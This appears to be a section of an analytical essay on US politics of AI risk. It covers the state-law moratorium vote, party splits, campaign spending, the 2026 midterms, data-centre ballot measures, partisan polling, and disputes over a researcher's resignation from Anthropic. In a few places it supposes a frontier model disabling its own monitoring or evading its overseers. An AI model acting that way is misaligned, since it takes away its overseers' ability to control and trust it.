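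### The moratorium and the Republican split

The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. In the clearest early vote in Congress, on 1 July 2025, the Senate removed this moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

That result makes the parties look more united than they were. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Democrats wanted to preserve state regulation, while many Republicans did not want the federal government to overrule the states or protect large technology companies. Senators could therefore vote together without agreeing on how dangerous AI was.

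The policy tool had split the Republican coalition. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Elon Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and Cruz on one side. On the other it places populists such as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The two camps also disagreed about skilled immigration, and some conservatives still resented technology companies for removing Trump from their platforms.

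In *the devil you know*, Leicht explains why the technology camp was losing ground. The camp's strength is its money. It brings the party few votes, so it does best on subjects that most voters ignore, such as cryptocurrency. AI used to be one of those subjects, but once it became a matter of jobs and child safety, the camp had to contend with groups that can sway elections.

The White House continued to side with the industry. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, see the order as plainly favoring industry lobbyists over consumers. Some of Trump's allies had already objected to his approach. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative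 Institute for Family Studies blamed the influence of David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, whose interests he called "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

It is unclear how much organised strength the populists have. A group called Humans First claims to represent Trump's supporters on AI, but sources familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

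### Democrats without a common position

Democrats had a strong incentive to oppose whatever Trump's technology allies wanted. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) gives an early example. After the Trump administration began using AI to cut government, many congressional Democrats demanded that it stop doing so, while saying they supported AI that complied with existing law. They were responding more to what the other party had done than to any Democratic doctrine about technology.

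By February 2026, a growing number of Democratic candidates had put AI regulation at the centre of their campaigns, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026). But in August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticised the party for still not having set out a vision for the technology.

Progressives moved fastest and proposed strict policies. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Matt Little, a House candidate in Minnesota, was expected to join the push for a national ban on building data centres. On 29 October, House progressives introduced a resolution against any public bailout of AI companies. *AI Money Went Looking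 for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the resolution as a warning, since nobody had proposed such a bailout.

These proposals raise questions about government power and corporate wealth that the parties have fought over for a century, so they are more likely to produce party-line votes than Idaho's inspection rule was. But Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was also looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance by AI, where the two groups have long agreed.

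### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of campaign groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its backers include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Each network supports candidates from both parties through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

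Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Her figures come from federal filings as of 6 November, and the larger one includes some newer populist groups as well as Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives higher figures of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure is the group's own and may include spending that does not appear in the filings Gage used. Both sources show advocates of regulation spending more than the industry's side, contrary to the common view that the industry is rich and its critics have little money. These totals exclude Musk, who runs an AI company and put more than $445 million into the election.

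The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future, which was on the industry's side, opposed Bores, and he lost. But Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a pause in building data centres.

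After that, both networks largely withdrew from close races. As Curi notes, they also mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, so viewers would have learned little about where either party stood. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, made AI the subject of their attacks. Nearly all the candidates they targeted were Republicans, so those attacks gave voters a much clearer cue about which party is against the AI industry.

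### The November elections and the data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reported, with some contests undecided, that they would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 228 of the 435 House seats. They won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, all normally safe for Republicans.

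On the same day, voters in ten states decided local questions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), the most careful count, was written for the elections reference site Ballotpedia and lists 41 measures, of which 40 went against data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same totals after a full count.

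Other reports give different counts, mainly because they appeared earlier. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures the morning after the election, with 33 restrictions passed, six more projected to pass and five places yet to report. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted 41 measures, at least 33 of which had gone against data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counted nearly 40 measures, and NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted for restrictions, without listing them. In all of these reports, the industry lost almost everywhere. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

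The New Republic's headline is wrong about what people voted for. Sorting Bonatesta's 40 results by type gives a more varied picture:

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 |
| Partial ban approved | 12 |
| Six-month pause approved | 3 |
| Other binding rule approved | 5 |
| Rezoning, land use or development terms refused | 6 |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 9 |

Ohio accounted for 21 of the 40. Voters had also decided six local measures earlier in the year, all against data centres, and three more were due in December. These places were not a random sample of the country, because a question usually reaches the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute.

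### Opposing a data centre is not fearing catastrophe

The votes are poor evidence that Americans believe in catastrophic risk from AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Betz (2026) likewise mentions electricity costs, land use and local control in the Fox Business article *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Many of the Midwestern measures limit electrical demand, typically to 25 megawatts, which is a sensible way to protect the power grid but not a rule that someone worried about losing control of AI would have much reason to choose.

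People can vote on a local data center ban without evaluating any laboratory finding about AI. A resident who thinks AI is harmless may still not want a noisy data center near her house, and someone who expects AI to escape human control may see no point in a local ban, because the company can build elsewhere and train the same model.

Politicians sometimes combine warnings about extinction with other complaints about the AI industry. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. If candidates keep putting electricity bills, lost jobs and extinction into one case against the industry, voters may come to accept or reject all of it together. A homeowner who dislikes data centres might then believe alarming test results because they come from her side, and her opponents might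 dismiss them for the same reason.

The local votes did not follow party lines closely. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, bans won 76% and 77% of the vote, majorities so large that they almost certainly included many Republicans.

### Was it a vote about AI or about Trump?

Some Democrats and journalists read the congressional results as a defeat for the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores said that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

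Others, including Allen (2026) in *The Trump obliteration*, treat the election as a verdict on Trump. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) warns that rejecting Trump and his party doesn't necessarily show what else voters want. An analysis by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which less than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as their most important issue. In a Gallup poll, the subject came tenth out of eleven.

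These figures are compatible with the exit poll. A voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue, and people are more inclined to say AI matters when a question mentions it. Cato also notes that, in the states it examined, people who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote for the Democrat. Those voters may have switched because of AI, or they may already have been Democrats who had heard their candidates talk about it.

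The campaign groups' results support the second reading. Public First backed candidates in both parties for the same cause, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. A candidate's party predicted the result better than his backers' position on AI. Gage credits the two populist groups with eleven victories, but these look less impressive for the same reason. The groups targeted only ten people, because Husted is on both lists, and nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing against Republicans.

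The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, goes further and denies that running against technology helped at all. It cites a claim by Adam Kovacevich, founder of a technology industry group, that Democratic candidates for governor did better if they had not backed data-centre bans. But candidates who backed bans may have run in different kinds of states, so this comparison cannot settle the question either.

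Trump's unpopularity probably explains most of the Democratic victory, since the victory was so widespread. AI may still have decided a few close contests, particularly in Ohio, but nobody has yet separated its effect there from the national swing. The local ballots are much better evidence of what people think about data centres, because they were about nothing else.

### What the new Congress may do to party lines

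The new Democratic majority has reasons to make AI a party issue. It will run the committees and choose the witnesses, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. Several technology executives and investors paid for Republican campaigns, so hearings about their companies will easily turn into hearings about Republican donors. The new members include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote prominent AI bills in Colorado and California. Most of the Republicans whom Public First backed will not be in Congress. Once Democrats write detailed bills, Congress will also have to choose between policy tools that the early, vague agreement did not address.

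The Senate's rules discourage partisanship on AI, because anyone who wants a law has to find a version that some Republicans can support. Most laws need 60 votes there, so 54 Democrats would need six Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passed. The Cato Institute sees room for agreement on privacy, surveillance, autonomous weapons and children's use of chatbots. Democrats who would rather have a campaign issue than a law don't need Republican support.

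Republicans do not have to take the industry's side either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Other Republicans can also see how data centres fared on the ballot.

On balance, the new Congress makes it more likely that members will split by party, at least in votes on strong regulation. It is less clear that they will also split over the evidence. An early test will come when a Democratic-led committee publishes a safety finding about an American frontier model. Republicans who oppose new rules could still accept the finding, as Idaho's legislators accepted inspections while disagreeing about bias. If they reject it, and had accepted similar findings before Democrats led the committee, the parties will be divided over facts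 as well as policy.

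## Where American voters divide on AI risk and where they do not

Republican and Democratic voters give fairly similar answers when asked how dangerous AI is in general. They differ more over how fast it should develop, and since 2024 they have switched positions on whether they trust the government to regulate it. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question, so a poll can usually be found to support either the claim that AI divides the parties or the claim that it doesn't.

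Small gaps between the parties may also be due to chance. A poll's published margin of error applies to its whole sample. The margin for a difference between two parties is about twice as large, because each party supplies only part of the sample. In a poll of 1,300 people, a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

### How dangerous voters think AI is

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Its report *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In 2023 the figures were 59% and 46%. Since concern had fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats, a later survey could find a gap again. The question is also broad enough that someone tired of customer-service chatbots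 and someone who expects human extinction could give the same answer.

In a national poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The gap was wider on strict government regulation, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported. Eichen and colleagues nevertheless describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation. Majorities of both support it, and party had no significant effect after they controlled for ideology, income, age and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of what makes Republicans differ from Democrats, while a politician seeking votes would still face the full 12-point gap.

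A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans on AI risk. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans thought it would be very or extremely beneficial.

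Asking about AI in general can hide disagreement about particular harms. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults what effect AI would have over the next ten years, first on the country and then on particular areas of life. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these shares for people who expected a negative effect:

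| Expected a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |

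The 5-point gap in the first row is within the roughly 7-point margin of error for a difference between the parties. The gaps over jobs and the environment are well outside it. Americans were divided by party over the environment long before AI data centres existed, so many people may be applying their existing environmental views to AI.

*The Politics of AI* (2026) examines whether Democrats and Republicans differ on AI because of their politics or because of the work they do. It reports that Democrats used AI more often in early 2026, at 30.1% against 25%, but that this difference is not significant after accounting for education. Only the difference in the perceived risk of losing a job to AI remains after this kind of adjustment, so Democrats' greater worry about jobs does not just reflect the kinds of jobs they have.

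Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with the American campaign network, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It asked whether AI might destroy humanity and grouped respondents by how they voted in 2024. On both the left and the right, 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) stresses how closely the two sides agree. But 26% of voters on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17% on the right, while 29% and 27% saw a moderate one. In total, 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. This 11-point gap is modest for American politics, though larger than the gaps in the general questions from 2025. The questions were worded too differently to tell whether the parties have moved apart.

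### Speed, pauses and competition with China

In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. According to the AP's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% answered "too fast", including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans.

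That gap is much wider than the gap over general danger, but it does not necessarily mean that the parties disagree about evidence. Whether a technology is moving too fast depends on both how dangerous it is and what would be lost by slowing it down. In the same poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with other countries highly important.

Politico's poll allows a closer comparison because it asked the same people about danger and about a pause in AI development. On the left, 58% supported a pause and 28% wanted development to continue unabated, compared with 44% and 40% on the right. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) points to the wish to stay ahead of China, particularly among Trump's voters. This is the race argument, that a country must not slow AI development because a rival would take the lead.

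Based on the totals, rivalry with China appears to explain less of the division than Goddard's headline implies. Support for a pause was lower than belief in at least a moderate risk of destruction on both sides, by 14 points on the left and 17 on the right. The gap between the two sides was 11 points on the risk and 14 on a pause, so most of the disagreement about pausing could come from disagreement about the risk. Confirming this would require individual respondents' answers, because some people may want a pause without fearing destruction.

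By the time of the poll, prominent politicians had also taken clear positions on a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence earlier that month, and Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. The Blaze suggests that this contrast explains part of the gap. It may, but Democrats already leaned towards caution. In a Fox News poll reported in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025). Majorities of every group preferred careful development, but Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans.

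People seem less supportive of caution when they are asked to accept that it could leave the country behind. Fox mentioned foreign competition, but only as part of a choice between a careful approach that managed risks and a rapid one that kept the country ahead, and the careful approach won easily. Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Goddard reports that people were split.

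Other questions about China are hard to interpret. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Only 5% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans expected a positive effect, while 47% and 40% expected a negative one and about 3 in 10 in each party were unsure. Some people presumably meant that the United States would fall behind, which is a reason to develop AI faster. Others presumably had the nearly opposite worry that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

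In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opposition to new data centres nearby grew in both parties in the months before the elections. Between spring and summer, it rose 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and 15 points among Republicans, to 54%.

### Trust changed sides with the presidency

Pew asked about confidence in the government and in AI companies in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026, when Trump was. The second survey had 5,119 respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the shares with little or no confidence are:

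| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

Republicans were more distrustful than Democrats by 16 points in 2024, but two years later Democrats were more distrustful by 13 points. Overall distrust rose only from 62% to 67%, so the total alone does not show this reversal.

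Some of this shift is reasonable. Respondents were asked whether the government will regulate AI *effectively*, and Trump's administration opposed most regulation, so a Democrat who wants strict rules has good grounds for less confidence in it than in Biden's. The Republican shift is harder to defend on those grounds. A majority of Republicans favoured strict regulation in the Massachusetts poll, yet Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate under a president who resisted regulation. Many of them may have answered based on whether they liked the people in charge.

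Attitudes to foreign regulators followed a similar pattern. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China, with somewhat more distrust among Republicans (81%) than Democrats (73%).

Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their opinions of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of America's most visible brands, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia and Meta widened too. Anthropic's gap was just 1 point, even though the company had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous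 weapons. This suggests that Republicans don't simply copy the president's opinions of AI companies, though perhaps most had not heard about the dispute.

Neither party has won much trust on AI. Polls that make people choose between the two make opinion look more partisan than it is, because many people pick the party they usually support. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better. Democrats led by 51% to 46%, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. The AP-NORC poll also let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally. About 4 in 10 Americans said they trusted neither, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

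### A poll with almost no party gap

The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls partisan differences "negligible". In the survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A rule against building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it was supported by 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans.

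Those two questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which raises measured support and shrinks the differences between groups. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans really favour a rule, but a quarter of the people in each party say "agree" automatically. The poll will show 85% and 70%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Pollsters can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

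The statement about an off switch was also hard to object to because it did not mention who would control the switch or what a shutdown might do to a hospital that relied on the system. Another item combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Anyone who accepted the first claim but distrusted Congress could not answer accurately.

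Most of the institute's other policy questions made voters choose between two approaches. This format is better in one respect, because each option came with its strongest objection, but the result depends on the alternative offered. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. That 42-point difference is larger than any party gap in these polls.

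The institute's own figures also show more disagreement than the word "negligible" suggests. 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The report gives the widest party gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls, which more Republicans supported. Yet 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would have barred a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, a gap of 14 points. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so a measured gap of 5 points could reflect no real gap or one of about 12 points.

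The institute's own results do not always agree either. In the June poll, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process before companies release advanced models. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports another of the institute's results on such a process, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in support.

The broad finding holds despite these objections. The AP-NORC poll, which had no advocacy sponsor, found that about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The institute's evidence is weaker on whether the parties would still agree about a detailed law with costs and an agency to enforce it.

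### What sponsors choose to ask

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answers to publicise. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (October 2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Eleven months later, in a week when warnings about AI were prominent in the news, Politico found only 48% in favour of a pause, with 22% undecided. The samples differed, but the condition "until safety is proven" probably also raised support in the institute's poll, since it makes a pause sound temporary and opposition reckless.

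Groups on the left and right also use polls to test political messages. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, criticises an AI survey by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research. It points out that the last slide of Blue Rose's report says the purpose was to find the rhetoric about AI that most "increases support for Democrats". Such a poll can still measure opinion fairly if it asks ordinary questions before testing slogans. But it will concentrate on subjects that help one side, so its choice of subjects is not good evidence of what voters care about.

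The conservative Institute for Family Studies, whose Michael Toscano had criticised the White House's AI policy, surveyed almost 6,200 people in six states and nationally. In the institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, 71% of voters had a negative view of AI's effect on society and 29% found it intriguing or exciting, which leaves nobody in the middle. Annenberg offered a middle answer, which 35% of people chose, while 39% expected a negative effect on the country. The institute also compared statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen, and voters preferred the pope's and the senator's. If voters saw the names, some may have been rating the speaker rather than the statement.

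Universities also simplify survey results. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the press release for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is true, but 77% of Democrats held this view compared with 53% of Republicans, and a headline about "majorities in both parties" would not show that 24-point gap.

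### Beliefs about who will gain and lose

The best evidence that AI could become a much more partisan subject comes from *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how they expected AI to affect prices, products and jobs. They mainly wanted to know how people connected these effects, for example whether someone who expected AI to replace workers also expected it to harm consumers.

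Researchers used latent class analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups in a set of answers. It assumes that each group has its own probability of giving each answer, then finds the groups that best account for the combinations people gave. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports four groups. People at one end expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and those at the other expected companies to use it to replace workers while consumers suffered.

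People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Beliefs about AI also divided voters along existing party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

Their data support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Like Kahan's climate survey, this one covers a single moment, so it can't show whether people took their beliefs from their party or would change them if a politician campaigned on the subject. "Easily" is therefore a prediction. But the other polls fit the idea that the parties are already dividing over economic harm. Annenberg found a 16-point gap between the parties over jobs, three times the gap over AI's effect on the country. When it asked in the spring about people's own jobs and hours, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were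 worried.

The division over jobs is separate from concern about loss of control, since a voter may expect mass unemployment from AI that works exactly as its makers intend. But that division could spread to other risks if candidates keep combining them with job losses in one argument against the industry.

### Would both parties believe the same new finding?

Republicans and Democrats seem to differ too little on how dangerous AI is for fear of it to mark someone as a Democrat. The Wisconsin survey found a gap of less than 2 percentage points between them on whether AI is very risky. Politico found an 11-point gap, but a clear majority of voters on the right still saw at least a moderate chance that AI will destroy humanity. By comparison, the cultural groups that Kahan studied on climate change stood more than 4 points apart on a scale of 0 to 10.

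But these polls measure how afraid people are, not how evidence changes their fear. Two equally worried parties could still diverge after reading the same report if they trust its publisher differently, as the two readers in the Bayesian example did. Pew's tie in June 2025 is a reason for caution, because Republicans and Democrats reached the same level of concern after two years of moving in opposite directions.

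People may also share a fear without having looked at any evidence for it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator*. His worry is sincere, but a pollster could learn little from it about how he would react to a report that a model had disabled its own monitoring.

None of these polls gives party figures on whether people believe a particular test result. The Wisconsin survey comes closest, with questions about AI "hallucinations", or made-up answers. About 74% of respondents knew that an AI system can be wrong even when it gives a definite answer, but Eom and colleagues do not break that figure down by party. That fact is also easy to accept, because more than half of the respondents had seen such errors themselves. But few people will ever watch a frontier model evade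 its overseers, so nearly everyone has to rely on whoever tested for it.

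## Distrust of the people who report the findings

Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from a few companies, a few nonprofits, and researchers who often know one another, so doubts about these people quickly become doubts about the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, such doubts became a national political argument, mainly over METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and a young researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Many of the facts critics raised are true, but few show that any particular finding is wrong. The professional firms that some critics would prefer can have larger conflicts of interest than METR does.

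### Who is supposed to gain from alarm

Critics often accuse AI developers of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules it must follow to its own advantage. Large companies can afford the lawyers and testing teams that strict rules require, but start-ups often can't, so companies already at the frontier may benefit from telling legislators that AI is dangerous. Critics also call the warnings hype, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and therefore worth buying.

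Anthropic has tried to influence AI rules. Its head, Dario Amodei, gave money to the campaign network that wants stricter rules, and the company shared a draft bill with Congress that later leaked. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly put safety ahead of revenue. For example, it supported a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and it puts strict biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz, a writer worried about AI, agrees that such steps were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

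In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz also answers the charge that AI companies hype the danger. He says they discourage their employees from talking about extinction, so the most worried feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would have little reason to discourage such talk. But it might prefer its chief executive to deliver the message, so the argument weakens the charge without refuting it. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still want rules that suit Anthropic.

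Critics on the left more often object that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. They also suspect safety groups of being too friendly with AI companies. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, accused these groups of "coziness around AI development". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill with Sanders to halt data-centre construction, but when she called AI's dangers "existential" she meant problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The disagreement is mostly about priorities. Congress has limited time, so hearings on extinction might take time from hearings on deepfakes, whether or not the risk of extinction is real.

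People who play down the danger have money at stake too. Jensen Huang, who has argued against a broad slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI developers their chips. The industry's campaign network, Leading the Future, has a sister nonprofit called Build American AI. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the nonprofit's message that China's AI progress is a threat. They also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED. She and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, later connected the nonprofit to two X accounts, one that mocked "doomers" and another that posed as a doomer and posted violent threats. Obsolete is itself a critic of the industry, so its claims need as much checking as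 the industry's.

### Was Jacob Coxon's resignation staged?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 170 million views, and within days senators cited it in calls for federal oversight. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, Trump's former technology adviser, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

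Conservative outlets made a case for distrusting Coxon. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) points out that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, although he was a junior employee who had spent less than two months at the company (other reports say about four). Three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted his message within 15 minutes. In 2022 he had also received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic.

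The most damaging report came from Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley, which obtained a 9 September email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for Coxon. Two people who knew of the arrangement said the firm was working with him. That same day, the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats this as proof that he misled the public.

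Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, but that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. He told people who called him a plant, "I'm real and these are my real beliefs." The Post wrote that his accusers had "little evidence", which Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, took as an admission that they had some. She also complained that AI was turning into a fight between left and right, as climate change had.

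Coxon clearly planned the publicity, since he gave a newspaper an exclusive. If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Baier was also misleading. But the email is dated the day after his post, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Washington Post. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. None of this shows that someone arranged for him to resign or that he doesn't believe what he wrote. Even Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who attacks the campaign in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, considers his fear heartfelt.

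Coxon's post claimed that AI could kill everyone and that the people building it believe this. The truth of the first claim does not depend on him, but he was reporting the second as a witness, and his misleading answer on television is a reason to trust him less. However, the second claim has support from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and publicly put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Townhall concedes that the questions about Coxon do not disprove his claims, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* makes the same point about the Pirate Wires report.

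### Effective altruism as a political label

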